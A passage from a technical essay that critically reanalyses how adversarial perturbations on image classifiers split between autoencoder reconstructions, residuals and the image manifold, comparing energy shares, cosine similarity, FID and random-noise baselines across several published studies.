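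That failure is less surprising because G also fails to reproduce much of the clean image. The clean residual is 2.3 times as long as the perturbation on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 times as long on ImageNet. An autoencoder that loses this much detail could easily leave out a faint pattern too, whether or not the pattern is related to the class.

*Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* uses this dependence on image quality, which it measures by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). On this logarithmic scale, 20 decibels corresponds to a typical error of 10% of the brightness range and 30 decibels to about 3%. The method first trains a VAE with a blurry output of 20 to 22 decibels, to keep most of a planted perturbation in the residual, and then targets 28 to 30 decibels for the final, purified images. If the CIFAR-10 norms come from the usual preprocessing, the CD-VAE's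 reconstructions have a PSNR of about 25 decibels, between the two settings. The comparison is loose, because planted perturbations differ from PGD attacks, but it shows why an energy share is hard to interpret without the size of the clean residual. Testing whether the class term adds anything to the effect of blur requires controls such as random noise of the same size.

### Relative change and cosine similarity

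Some metrics, such as relative change, make the contrast between the parts look much larger than the energy shares do. Relative change is the length of the change to a part divided by the length of the part. On CIFAR-10 it is 43% (5.42/12.72) for the residual and 2% (1.11/49.56) for the reconstruction. On ImageNet it is 32% for the residual and 4% for the reconstruction.

The relative changes on CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of 19, but only part of that gap comes from the attack. δ_R is 4.9 times as long as δ_G, and the clean reconstruction is 3.9 times as long as the clean residual, which together give the factor of 19. On ImageNet, the attack contributes a factor of 2.5 and the sizes of the clean parts contribute 3.1, for a gap of 7.7. The clean sizes therefore account for more than half of the ImageNet gap on a log scale. Even if an attack changed both parts by the same amount, the residual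 would show the greater relative change because it is smaller.

Relative change measures how strongly a disturbance stands out against its background. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) used it to study detectors that identify AI-generated images from the difference between an image and its reconstruction. For a detector that uses pixel differences, attacks changed that signal by an average of nearly 90% of its original length. They note that clean residuals are small, so a slight perturbation can obscure the information the detector needs. This explains why the detector fails, but it does not give the fraction of the perturbation that fell in the residual.

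Comparing the lengths of the parts before and after an attack can also mislead, in the opposite direction. On CIFAR-10, the average residual grows only 6%, from 12.72 to 13.45, even though δ_R is 43% as long as the clean residual. δ_R is almost at right angles to the clean residual, so it changes the residual's direction much more than its length. Measuring the change requires subtracting one residual from the other and taking the length of the difference.

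Cosine similarity measures that change of direction. It is 1 for two images that point the same way as vectors and 0 for two at right angles. Yang and colleagues report an average of 0.9997 between G(x) and G(x′), and 0.9460 between R(x) and R(x′). These figures are largely the relative change in another form. When a change is small and roughly at right angles to the original, the cosine is about

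1 − ½(relative change)².

Squaring the relative change enlarges its bias. The shortfall from 1 is 0.054 for the residual and 0.0003 for the reconstruction, a ratio of 180 to 1. δ_R has about 24 times the energy of δ_G on CIFAR-10 and about 6 times on ImageNet.

The paper does not specify which dataset the cosines describe, and its norms are inconclusive. For the residual, the norms imply a cosine of about 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 on ImageNet, so the reported 0.9460 looks like an ImageNet figure. For the reconstruction, they imply 0.9998 and 0.9991, and the reported 0.9997 is closer to the CIFAR-10 value. Different preprocessing might explain the mismatch, since adding the channel means back makes G(x) longer without affecting the change, which pushes its cosine closer to 1. Because the cosine depends on where zero brightness lies, it is a poor basis for deciding where a perturbation went.

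### Correlation between codes

The correlation between the codes z and z′ has a similar problem. For each entry of the code, Yang and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between its values on the clean images and its values on the attacked ones. Their histogram of these correlations runs from about 0.965 to 1, and they conclude that G is robust to the perturbations.

The correlation compares the effect of the attack with the natural variation between images, which is large. If an attack added an independent random change to a code entry, with a standard deviation 14% of the entry's own, the correlation would still be 0.99. At a correlation of 0.965, that percentage could be as high as 27%. If an attack shifted an entry by the same amount for every image, the correlation would stay at exactly 1. The reported p-value of 0 adds little, since it only rules out zero correlation between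 an image's code and the code of a nearly identical image.

A small change in the code can also become a large change in the decoded image, or the reverse, depending on the decoder. The correlations support the view that most of the information in the code survives the attack, but they can't be converted into a share of the perturbation.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

The remaining metric is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced to judge the quality of generated images. It passes two sets of images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and records the features that the network computes for each image. It then summarises each set of features by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, as though the features followed a normal distribution, and calculates

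FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value means that the two sets are more alike. In the original tests, FID rose steadily as the researchers added more noise or blur.

The FID between clean and attacked images is 0.90 for the reconstructions and 22.31 for the residuals. Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence that attacks barely change the reconstruction. But FID compares whole sets of images, so it doesn't measure how much each image changed, which is what matters here. If an attack swapped the reconstructions of dogs and parrots within a set, every image would change completely and the FID would still be zero. FID is also incomplete as a comparison of sets. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes it as a convenient Gaussian proxy and points out that different sets of features can receive the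 same score.

FID also depends on a neural network that can itself be attacked. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) used PGD to push the Inception features of ImageNet photographs away from their original values. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.01, about a third of the limit in the CD-VAE measurement, raised the FID between the original and altered photographs from 0 to 7,929. They also optimised images of noise to produce the same features as real photographs, and these images reached an FID of 1.05. That is close to the 0.90 for the reconstructions, although the noise looks nothing like ImageNet photographs.

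These attacks targeted Inception itself, while the CD-VAE experiment attacked other classifiers. But adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks, so part of the 22.31 may reflect how the perturbation affects Inception rather than how much of it is in the residual. FID may also mislead on residuals because they are an unusual input for Inception. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reviews evidence that FID can mislead on datasets that differ from ImageNet, such as human faces, and residuals resemble ImageNet photographs even less than faces do.

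Energy shares avoid these problems because they compare all the parts with the same perturbation in the same units. A full report would give the size of the clean residual and the average squared lengths of δ, δ_G and δ_R, from which a reader can calculate the cross term and the aligned share.

### Larger perturbations

Yang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet measurement with higher limits on the perturbation's size. The first three columns after ε give the average ℓ2 norms they reported, and the last three are calculated from those norms.

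| ε | δ | δ_G | δ_R | Length of δ_G relative to δ | Energy share of δ_G | Aligned share of δ_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 39.09 | 16.56 | 40.97 | 0.42 | 18% | 4% |
| 48/255 | 207.24 | 63.87 | 192.35 | 0.31 | 9% | 12% |
| 96/255 | 381.01 | 155.67 | 337.48 | 0.41 | 17% | 19% |
| 144/255 | 533.11 | 270.85 | 446.07 | 0.51 | 26% | 28% |
| 255/255 | 790.63 | 430.33 | 653.33 | 0.54 | 30% | 31% |

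Their explanation is that attackers first distort the class information in the residual, then move on to the reconstruction when given a larger limit. If so, the relative length of δ_G should be smallest at the smallest limit. Instead, it falls from 0.42 at that limit to 0.31 at 48/255. Its rise from 0.31 to 0.54 at larger limits does fit the explanation.

The aligned share does rise at every step, from 4% to 31%. The high ratio at 8/255 therefore comes from the sideways change, which is large relative to the small perturbation. From 48/255 on, the cross term is slightly positive and δ_R is shorter than δ, so the partial cancellation at 8/255 does not persist. In this respect, the aligned share supports the authors' account better than the ratio of lengths.

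Neither measure shows that the attack has a preferred order, though, because each row describes the finished result of a separate attack. The reconstruction's share could also rise because G reacts differently to large perturbations, even if the attack's strategy stays the same. A pattern may be too faint to affect the code, but at six times the strength it may be encoded as part of the image. At 255/255 the perturbation is almost twice as long as the original image, and an autoencoder trained on clean photographs may respond to it unpredictably. The paper notes that attacks rarely use limits above 48/255 because larger ones change the image so drastically.

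A simple experiment could separate the two explanations by multiplying the perturbation that PGD finds at 8/255 by six and running the result through the autoencoder alongside the image from a real 48/255 attack. If the aligned share rises as much for the enlarged perturbation as for the real attack, the autoencoder's response explains the trend. If it stays near 4%, the larger attack produces a different kind of perturbation. Splitting the perturbation after every PGD step would then show whether the residual changes first.

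## Projecting the perturbation onto the image manifold

A CD-VAE needs class labels for training, and its two parts can partly cancel each other. Projecting the perturbation onto the image manifold is another way to locate it that avoids both problems. This method assumes that natural images lie near a surface, the image manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, but nearly every point in that space looks like static. Only some small changes to a photograph of a car produce another plausible photograph, such as turning the car slightly or changing the light. These changes are the manifold's local directions at that image, and they span a flat space called the tangent space.

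Let n be the number of values in an image and k the number of dimensions of the tangent space. The on-manifold part of a perturbation, δ_on, is the point in the tangent space closest to δ, and the off-manifold part is what remains:

δ = δ_on + δ_off.

The on-manifold and off-manifold parts are always at right angles, so their energy shares add up to 100%. Suppose an image has three pixels, and the only natural change brightens the first two equally, in the direction (1, 1, 0). An attack adds (0.03, −0.01, 0.04). The on-manifold part is the closest multiple of (1, 1, 0), which is (0.01, 0.01, 0). This leaves (0.02, −0.02, 0.04) off the manifold. The on-manifold part has about 8% of the energy.

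δ_on differs from δ_G, the change to the reconstruction, even if both come from the same autoencoder. When the attack is small and the network responds smoothly, δ_G also lies in the tangent space of the decoder's outputs. But the encoder determines where in that space it lands, and this need not be the point closest to δ. Yang and colleagues' norms even give a rough minimum for δ_on, because the component of δ along δ_G cannot be longer than the projection of δ onto the whole tangent space. On CIFAR-10, δ_on would have at least 7% of the energy, although δ_G has only 4%.

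### Attacks on images with a known manifold

Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural photographs, so Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew. FONTS contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. The letter, the typeface and six numbers describing the transformation determine every pixel of a 28-by-28 image.

The attacks on the classifiers had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and each stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed. For each attacked image, a search then varied six numbers to find the most similar clean image, while keeping the letter and typeface fixed. The search almost always led back to the original. The distance from the attacked image to the manifold was therefore nearly equal to the length of the perturbation δ, which suggests that the attack left the manifold almost at a right angle.

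For EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, Stutz and colleagues had to approximate the manifold. They took the 50 images closest to the attacked image, subtracted the original image x from each, and projected δ onto the space spanned by the differences. Again, the distance to the manifold was about the same as the length of δ. The result also held for the ℓ2 attack from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper. They also made adversarial examples by changing the latent code of a generative model instead of the pixels, and these stayed clearly closer to the manifold.

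However, the distance to the manifold is not very sensitive to the angle at which δ leaves it. If δ_on had 20% of the energy, the distance would still be 89% of the length of δ. Random noise would also leave the manifold almost at a right angle. On FONTS, six directions out of 784 capture 0.8% of the noise's energy on average, so its distance to the manifold would be more than 99% of its length. On EMNIST, 50 directions capture 6%, so the distance would be about 97%. The contrast with on-manifold examples doesn't rule out that adversarial perturbations leave the manifold at this angle for the same reason as random noise, because the researchers constructed those examples to stay on the manifold.

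The FONTS measurement also can't detect movement towards another letter. If an attack turned an E into an F by fading its bottom stroke, most of that change would count as off-manifold, because no shift, shear, scaling or rotation of an E removes a stroke.

Stutz and colleagues support the finding with a theoretical argument. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero on natural images, so they assume that the loss is constant along the manifold near x. The gradient then has no component along the manifold, so an attack that follows it moves perpendicular to the manifold.

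But a low loss doesn't by itself change the direction of the gradient. With two classes, let s be the score of the true class minus the score of the other. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its gradient is

∇L = −∇s / (1 + eˢ).

As the classifier becomes more confident, the gradient shrinks towards zero but still points opposite to ∇s. The argument therefore requires the score itself to be constant along the manifold near x. That may be true of some images, but a classifier that tells cats from dogs has to change its score somewhere between them.

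Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, proved that good generalisation does not determine the angle between a classifier's gradient and the tangent space, so the angle has to be measured. They constructed a problem in which a classifier makes no errors on new data, yet its gradient lies inside the tangent space for nearly half of the images and at right angles to it for nearly half.

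### Nudging the code of an autoencoder

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, measured it for photographs as well as digits, in support of a theory about how classifiers form their decision boundaries. They used an autoencoder to approximate the tangent space:

1. Encode the image x as a code of k numbers, and decode it to get the reconstruction G(x).
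2. Add a small amount to one entry of the code, decode again and subtract G(x). The difference shows how that entry changes the image.
3. Do the same for every other entry. The k difference images span the approximate tangent space.
4. Project δ onto this space to get δ_on.

The perturbations came from an ℓ2 version of PGD, which steps along the gradient instead of its sign. It ran for up to 50 steps and stopped once the classifier misclassified the image. On average, δ was 3.68 times as long as δ_on on MNIST, 5.59 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 times on ImageNet. These ratios correspond to angles of 74 to 80 degrees between the perturbation and the manifold, which Shamir and colleagues describe as roughly perpendicular.

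Viewed as an image, the off-manifold part resembled noise, but the on-manifold part often made visual sense. In an attack that changed an 8 to a 2, the on-manifold part darkened the strokes that close the two loops. In another, where the classifier mistook a plane for a ship, the on-manifold part tinted the ground blue, like the sea. Such features were hard to see on ImageNet, where the same amount of change is spread over far more pixels.

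Some of this structure comes from the projection. As Bordt and colleagues point out, even a random vector looks structured after projection onto the tangent space, because that space contains only changes the decoder can produce. In their user study, participants compared the on-manifold and off-manifold components of patterns that explain a classifier's decision, and judged the on-manifold component more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons. The changes in the examples from Shamir and colleagues are more specific, since they resemble features of the wrong class. But these are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often such features appeared.

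### The share that random noise would have

A random vector is also nearly perpendicular to any low-dimensional subspace, so an angle of 80 degrees means little without a baseline. We can derive one from a vector of n independent values drawn from the same zero-mean normal distribution. Rotation doesn't change this vector's distribution, so we can rotate the coordinates until the k-dimensional tangent space coincides with the first k axes. Each axis has the same expected energy, so the tangent space contains k/n of the vector's energy on average, and the vector is about √(n/k) times as long as its on-manifold part.

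Shamir and colleagues report this baseline next to their measurements. The energy shares in the table are calculated from their figures.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per image, n | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Code entries, k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of δ relative to δ_on, attack | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Length of δ relative to δ_on, random noise | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
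| Energy share of δ_on, attack | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Energy share of δ_on, random noise | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |

The attack is more on-manifold than random noise on MNIST, where δ_on has 3.6 times the energy expected by chance, and on ImageNet, where it has 1.4 times. On CIFAR-10, it is less on-manifold than noise, with about three quarters of the expected energy. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the ratio is low for MNIST because even a linear classifier can classify the digits well, but that would not explain the ImageNet result.

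The averaging matters a little, because inverting and squaring an average ratio gives a smaller number than averaging the energy shares of individual images. The true shares for the attacks can therefore only be higher than those in the table. If the ratio typically varied by about 30% between CIFAR-10 images, the average share there would be about the same as for random noise. The baseline is also slightly too low. The paper's appendix presents √(n/k) as an upper bound on the average ratio for random vectors, but it is a lower bound. For MNIST, that average is about 7.3, so the attack is slightly more on-manifold relative to random vectors than a baseline of 7 suggests.

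Bordt and colleagues measured gradients instead of finished attacks. On all six datasets they studied, including digits, photographs, chest X-rays and retinal images, the gradient was more on-manifold than a random vector. They report the length of the on-manifold part as a fraction of the whole. For a random vector, this fraction is about √(k/n), where k is the number of values in the code and n is the number in the image. For 32-by-32 digits generated from a ten-number code, the gradient averaged 0.31, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector, which is 10% of the energy compared with 1%. In the CIFAR-10 part of their user study, the gradient averaged 0.27, compared with a chance level of about 0.22 for a code of 144 numbers.

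Before training, the digit classifier's gradient was no more on-manifold than a random vector. The on-manifold fraction rose quickly in the early steps, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely, but ended well above chance. After adversarial training, the fraction was 0.68. On balance, training therefore turned this network's gradient towards the manifold.

Bordt and colleagues trained their classifiers on images that an autoencoder had generated or reconstructed, so the training images lay exactly on the manifold used in the experiment. Shamir and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on ordinary images. This difference could explain why the two papers disagree about CIFAR-10, but the autoencoders, classifiers and classes also differed.

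The measurement has also been used for other purposes. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) applies it to attacks that try to recreate a classifier's training images. It warns that random vectors also have non-zero projections, and finds that the attacks' gradients often point away from the manifold. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) sets a separate size limit for each adversarial example used in training, based on the length of its on-manifold part. This method only needs that length to vary between examples, so it doesn't depend on whether attacks as a group are more perpendicular to the manifold than noise is.

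### What a linear classifier predicts

Two further results from Shamir and colleagues follow almost entirely from the norm ratios if the classifier is close to linear near the image, though they seem to show how little the on-manifold part matters. In the first, δ_on alone produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of the attack's effect on the classifier's scores on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the second, PGD had to travel much further to change the classifier's answer when it was confined to the manifold by projecting every step onto the tangent space.

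Let g be the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the true class's score, and let g_on be its on-manifold part. For a linear classifier, a perturbation δ changes this difference by ⟨g, δ⟩. An ℓ2 attack follows the gradient, so δ = a·g for some positive number a. Its total effect is a‖g‖². The on-manifold part is a·g_on, and its effect is a⟨g, g_on⟩. This equals a‖g_on‖², because the rest of g is perpendicular to g_on. Hence

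effect share of δ_on = ‖g_on‖² / ‖g‖² = energy share of δ_on.

Suppose the score difference has to rise by m before the answer changes. The shortest perturbation that achieves this has length m/‖g‖. If the perturbation has to stay in the tangent space, only g_on contributes to the rise, and the shortest length is m/‖g_on‖. An on-manifold perturbation must therefore be longer than an unrestricted one by a factor of ‖g‖/‖g_on‖, which is the norm ratio r. An off-manifold perturbation loses only the small contribution from g_on, so it has to be 1/√(1 − 1/r²) times as long as an unrestricted one.

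Each prediction in the next table comes from the norm ratio alone. The lengths are percentages of the length of an ordinary attack.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect share of δ_on, predicted | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Effect share of δ_on, measured | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Length of on-manifold attack, predicted | 368% | 559% | 550% |
| Length of on-manifold attack, measured | 364% | 623% | 570% |
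| Length of off-manifold attack, predicted | 104% | 102% | 102% |
| Length of off-manifold attack, measured | 103% | 101% | 102% |

The three norm ratios alone are enough to predict all the measured attack lengths to within about 10%, and the effect shares to within about one and a half percentage points. The lengths and shares are therefore not independent evidence that attacks avoid the manifold. They largely follow from the norm ratios, though they also show that the classifiers are nearly linear over such short distances.

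The remaining gaps could come from the classifiers not being exactly linear, the attacks taking many steps, or the on-manifold attack using steps ten times as large as those of the other two. On ImageNet, the on-manifold part has somewhat less effect than expected from its energy, but the paper rounds the effect share to a whole percent and gives no error range.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already used this algebra to study attacks confined to random subspaces. They proved that an attack limited to m random directions out of d must move an image about √(d/m) times as far as an unrestricted attack, if the decision boundary is not too curved. They tested the formula on two small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet. Even with attacks limited to 1% of the dimensions, the average distance exceeded the prediction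 by no more than 10%.

Their formula gives the right comparison for an on-manifold attack, which is the length an attack would need in a random subspace with as many dimensions as the autoencoder's code. That length is about 700% of the ordinary length on MNIST, 490% on CIFAR-10 and 650% on ImageNet. An attacker who has to stay in a small subspace would thus do better on the manifold than in random directions on MNIST and ImageNet, but worse on CIFAR-10. The energy shares show the same pattern, as they must algebraically.

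The effect share can differ from the energy share when an attack does not follow the gradient. Suppose the gradient for a two-pixel image is (3, 1) and the manifold runs along the first pixel. An ℓ2 attack is proportional to (3, 1), so 90% of its energy and 90% of its effect are on the manifold. An ℓ∞ attack changes both pixels by the same amount, so 50% of its energy and 75% of its effect are on the manifold. The norm also changes what the perturbation looks like. Shamir and colleagues show that ℓ2 perturbations tend to concentrate around the object, while ℓ∞ perturbations are just as strong in the background.

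For the split into a reconstruction and a residual, the same algebra predicts that the effect share of δ_G equals its aligned share, ⟨δ_G, δ⟩/‖δ‖². Yang and colleagues' norms give about 5% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet, but these figures are only a rough guide because they come from an ℓ∞ attack. A measured effect share of 30%, for example, would be a discovery, because it could not have been predicted from the norms alone.

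### How well the decoder approximates the manifold

All these numbers depend on the autoencoder. For simplicity, Shamir and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks, while the MNIST autoencoder covered all ten classes. But their CIFAR-10 examples include planes that the attack changed into birds or ships. An autoencoder trained without birds may have no code entry that makes a plane more like a bird. A meaningful change toward a bird would then count as off-manifold, which may contribute to the high norm ratio on CIFAR-10.

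The tangent space is also taken at the reconstruction G(x), which is far from x. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction is 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet. The attacks used for the norm ratios could move an image by at most 2, 0.5 and 2, respectively. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the reconstruction is more than 15 times as far from the image as the attacked image is. If the manifold is curved, its local directions at G(x) may differ from those near x.

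Shamir and colleagues also measured the effect shares at the reconstruction, G(x), by comparing how much adding δ or δ_on to it changed the classifier's scores. But PGD had computed δ for the original image, x, and the gradient at G(x) may differ from the one that the attack followed. Adding δ_on to x itself would be a direct test.

The paper's figures for reconstruction quality conflict. Besides the distances, it reports mean squared errors of 0.00003 for MNIST and 0.0001 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If these are averages per pixel value, multiplying them by n and taking the square root should give typical distances of about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9. The reported distances are 10 to 14 times larger.

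The distances are more believable than the squared errors. A squared error of 0.0001 corresponds to a PSNR of 40 decibels, which is unlikely for a CIFAR-10 code of 128 numbers and far above the CD-VAE's roughly 25 decibels. The squared errors would have to be roughly 190, 200 and 100 times larger to agree with the distances. These factors look like batch sizes, so the researchers may have divided by the number of images in a batch once too often. But even the shorter distances implied by the squared errors exceed the attack limits on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The choice changes the conclusion only for MNIST, where the squared error would put the reconstruction much closer to the image than the limit of 2.

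The length of the code also affects the result. A longer code gives the tangent space more dimensions, so δ_on gets more energy whatever the attack does. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their codes may have more dimensions than the true manifold. Bordt and colleagues ruled out the best generative models of the time because those models' codes were nearly as long as the images. When k equals n, every vector lies entirely in the tangent space.

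The baseline also assumes that all k entries change the image in different ways. If half of the 128 entries in the CIFAR-10 code duplicated the others, the tangent space would have 64 dimensions, and random noise would have 2.1% of its energy on the manifold instead of 4.2%. The attack has 3.2%, so it would then be more on-manifold than noise on all three datasets. Experimenters should therefore report both the length of the code and the number of independent directions the difference images span.

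### Principal components and blank borders

Before these experiments, researchers had already suggested that attacks perturb images in directions along which natural images hardly vary. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, looked for these directions with principal component analysis, which ranks them lowest.

For each image, they calculated the coefficient of every component and divided it by the coefficient's standard deviation in the training images, a step known as whitening. They then measured the variance of the last coefficients within the image, from the 2,500th on for CIFAR-10 and from the 700th on for MNIST. The variance was usually much larger for attacked images. For one-step attacks, a random attacked image had a larger variance than a random clean one in practically every case. For iterative attacks, this was true in about 93% of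 cases on CIFAR-10 and practically all on MNIST.

On MNIST, every one-step attack pushed the variance more than 10 billion standard deviations above the average for clean images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced this effect and traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero because the digits sit in the middle of the frame. The lowest-ranked components consist mainly of these pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. An attack that slightly brightens the border therefore stands out sharply, and whitening magnifies the change further because it divides by a number close to zero.

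On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images. This result doesn't fully explain the high detection rates that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported on the same dataset. Carlini and Wagner compared the average size of each coefficient instead of the variance within an image, and they used an attack that searches for the smallest possible perturbation.

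Almost any noise-like change would raise the variance of the last coefficients, which may explain those rates. On CIFAR-10, the last 573 of the 3,072 components would contain about 19% of the energy of random noise, whereas clean photographs have very little energy there. The detector's success shows that attacked images differ from clean ones, but not that attacks concentrate on these components more than noise does.

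The empty background around the characters may also account for part of the near-right angle on EMNIST. Stutz and colleagues note that certain background pixels in EMNIST never change, so any attack that alters them leaves the manifold. Their ℓ∞ attack could change each of those pixels by up to 0.3, but the tangent space, which was defined by 50 neighbouring images, could not reproduce those changes. Repeating the projection on only the pixels that vary in the training images would show how much the background contributes.

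## Control measurements with random noise, other classifiers and other perturbations

Shamir and colleagues reported a random-noise baseline alongside their projections, but Yang and colleagues report none for the CD-VAE. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' attacks change the reconstruction by only a fifth of the perturbation's length. But the reconstruction is blurry, and blurring removes fine detail whether it comes from an attack, sensor noise or the image itself. If random noise of the same size also changes the reconstruction by a fifth of its length, then the small change, δ_G, is due to the autoencoder and isn't specific to attacks.

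### The compression rate

The compression rate of a perturbation η is the length of the change in the output image divided by the length of the change in the input image:

CR(η) = ‖G(x + η) − G(x)‖ / ‖η‖.

For an attack, the numerator of the compression rate is the length of δ_G, so the square of the rate is the share of the perturbation's energy in δ_G. The rate calculated from Yang and colleagues' norms is 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.42 on restricted ImageNet.

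For small perturbations, the rate follows from the Jacobian of G. This is an n-by-n matrix J whose entries give the change in each output value per unit of change in each input value. Then

G(x + η) − G(x) ≈ Jη, so CR(η) ≈ ‖Jη‖ / ‖η‖.

The matrix scales n perpendicular input directions by factors s₁ to s_n, called its singular values. Random noise has the same energy in each direction on average, so

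average CR² ≈ (s₁² + … + s_n²) / n.

The rate for an attack depends on its direction and can lie anywhere between the smallest and the largest singular value. Suppose an image has two values. G preserves changes to the first and shrinks changes to the second to a tenth of their size. Noise then has a typical rate of 0.71, while an attack has a rate of 1 if it changes only the first value and 0.1 if it changes only the second. An attack whose rate is far below that of noise must lie in directions that G reproduces unusually badly.

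Principal component analysis gives a rough idea of how much noise a reconstruction can be expected to keep. It preserves k of n directions and erases the rest, so it shrinks noise to √(k/n) of its length, as in the baseline for projections. With about 120 components for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this rate would be 0.20. Shamir and colleagues' code for CIFAR-10 had 128 entries, so that rate would be unremarkable for an autoencoder of this kind.

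The Jacobian is not useful for the VQ-VAE that Yang and colleagues used for ImageNet. The model's output stays constant until part of the code switches to another codebook entry, so the Jacobian is zero almost everywhere. Extremely faint noise would usually have a rate of zero, whereas the attacks had a rate of 0.42. The noise in a control experiment therefore has to be as large as the attack.

### Random noise in diffusion models

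The nearest substitute for the missing control comes from another type of model, the diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. It can also purify an attacked image by adding noise and then running the denoising steps. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) added random noise of up to 8/255 per value to CIFAR-10 images and passed many noisy copies of each image through a diffusion model trained without a class term. The copies' average distance from their centre fell from 1.004 before purification to 0.241 afterwards.

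This result holds only if every copy receives the same random draws inside the model. With new draws each time, the distance grew to 3.282, which could be mistaken for the model amplifying noise. The distance grew because the draws affected the output's variance about 170 times as much as the differences between the inputs did.

The diffusion model thus shrinks noise to 0.24 of its length, and the CD-VAE shrinks attacks to 0.20. The two models lose different details, so we would still need to measure noise on the CD-VAE itself. The figures do show that a network can shrink perturbations this much without a class term, even when the perturbations aren't attacks.

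Yuezhang and Wei also compared noise with attacks and found almost identical behaviour. The distance from the purified image to the clean original averaged 3.598 for noise and 3.641 for PGD. However, most of this distance comes from changes that the diffusion model makes even to a clean image. Even an attack that passed through at full length, at right angles to those changes, would raise the distance only to about 3.76. The comparison is therefore not sensitive enough to show whether the model compresses attacks and noise equally.

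Their theory makes a more specific prediction. Each denoising step moves an image towards more probable images. If the images follow a normal distribution, a step of size h multiplies the component of a perturbation in direction i by

1 − h/σᵢ²,

where σᵢ² is the variance of the images in that direction. With h = 0.001, a direction with a variance of 1 keeps 99.9% of the perturbation at each step, and a direction with a variance of 0.01 keeps 90%. After 100 steps, about 90% remains in the first direction and less than 0.01% in the second. (The paper lists 0.01 as a standard deviation, but the steps would then enlarge the perturbation ninefold each time, so it is probably the variance.)

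The high-variance directions correspond to the image manifold, so the model preserves most of the on-manifold part of a perturbation and removes most of the off-manifold part. Yuezhang and Wei saw the same pattern when they followed a random perturbation through a real diffusion model. The perturbation shrank at the off-manifold rate at first, then more slowly as what remained became increasingly on-manifold.

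If autoencoders behave similarly, the share of an attack that appears in the reconstruction should roughly match the share that lies on the manifold. Shamir and colleagues found that the on-manifold share was similar for attacks and noise on CIFAR-10, so an autoencoder should compress both by similar amounts.

### Small changes can still be harmful

Even a strongly compressed perturbation can fool a classifier. Yuezhang and Wei attacked the diffusion model and the classifier together, using the same random draws for the attack and the test. The diffusion model's compression rate for noise was 0.231, and the classifier identified 23.7% of attacked images correctly, compared with 85.8% of clean ones. A version of the model that skips the noise-adding stage had a rate of 0.195, close to the CD-VAE's rate for attacks, and accuracy was 34.9%.

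They explain these figures by treating compression as a smaller size limit for the attack. At a rate of 0.231, a limit of 8/255 becomes about 1.8/255. They measured how small a perturbation could fool the classifier on each image, then counted the images that would still be classified correctly under the reduced limit. This predicted accuracies of 26.0% for the first model and 40.9% for the second. Both predictions are somewhat too high, perhaps because the attacks found directions that the models compress less than they compress noise.

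Yang and colleagues' attacks targeted a separately trained classifier of whole images and did not go through the autoencoder, so δ_G was not optimised to fool a classifier of reconstructions. It may well do less harm than these figures suggest, but its small size alone does not show that.

When δ_G is small, the attack barely moves the reconstruction, but the reconstruction isn't necessarily close to the original image. In the diffusion experiment, PGD moved images an average of 1.077 away from the clean originals, and purification increased the distance to 3.641. The CD-VAE also changes clean CIFAR-10 images by more than the attack does.

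### Attacks on a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues also varied the classifier under attack, and the result is the strongest evidence that blur alone does not explain the small δ_G. They adversarially trained a robust WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10, attacked it with PGD at the same limit of 8/255, and split the perturbations with the same CD-VAE. The lengths in the table are their averages, and the other figures are calculated from those lengths.

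| | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Length of δ | 5.60 | 6.57 |
| Length of δ_G | 1.11 | 4.14 |
| Length of δ_R | 5.42 | 4.68 |
| Compression rate | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Energy share of δ_G | 4% | 40% |
| Energy share of δ_R | 94% | 51% |
| Aligned share of δ_G | 5% | 44% |

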